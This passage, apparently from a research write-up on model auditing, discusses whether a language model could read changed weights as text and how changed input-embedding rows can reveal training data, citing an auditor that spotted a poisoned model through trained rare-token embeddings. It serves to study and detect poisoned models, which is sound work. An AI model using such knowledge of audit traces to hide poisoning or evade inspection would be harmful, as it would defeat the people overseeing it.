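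A language model that reads weights as text would have less to read if it were given only the changed weights, but for most models the reduction is too small to matter. Kundu found that printing a weight takes at least 2.6 tokens, so the 1.5 billion changed weights in the smaller Tulu model would take about four billion. Their positions, which a reader needs when the changes are scattered, would add more. In the Qwen model trained with plain SGD, only about 800,000 weights changed, and these would take about two million tokens plus the positions. A language model could read that many in sections, but the Turing tests give no evidence that it would understand them.

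The zeros may be more informative in the input embeddings, where each row belongs to one token. If a model keeps its input and output embeddings in separate tables, an input row receives a gradient only when its token appears in the training text. Astra used a similar clue to recognize the thoroughly poisoned model: a few special tokens that almost never occur in normal text had trained embeddings. After RL, the changed rows might show that the training text was full of chemical names or a particular programming language, but they would reveal little about what the model learned to do with them. Rounding could also hide the change for a token that did appear. The models in the Turing test had no RL, so this idea has yet to be tried on an RL difference.
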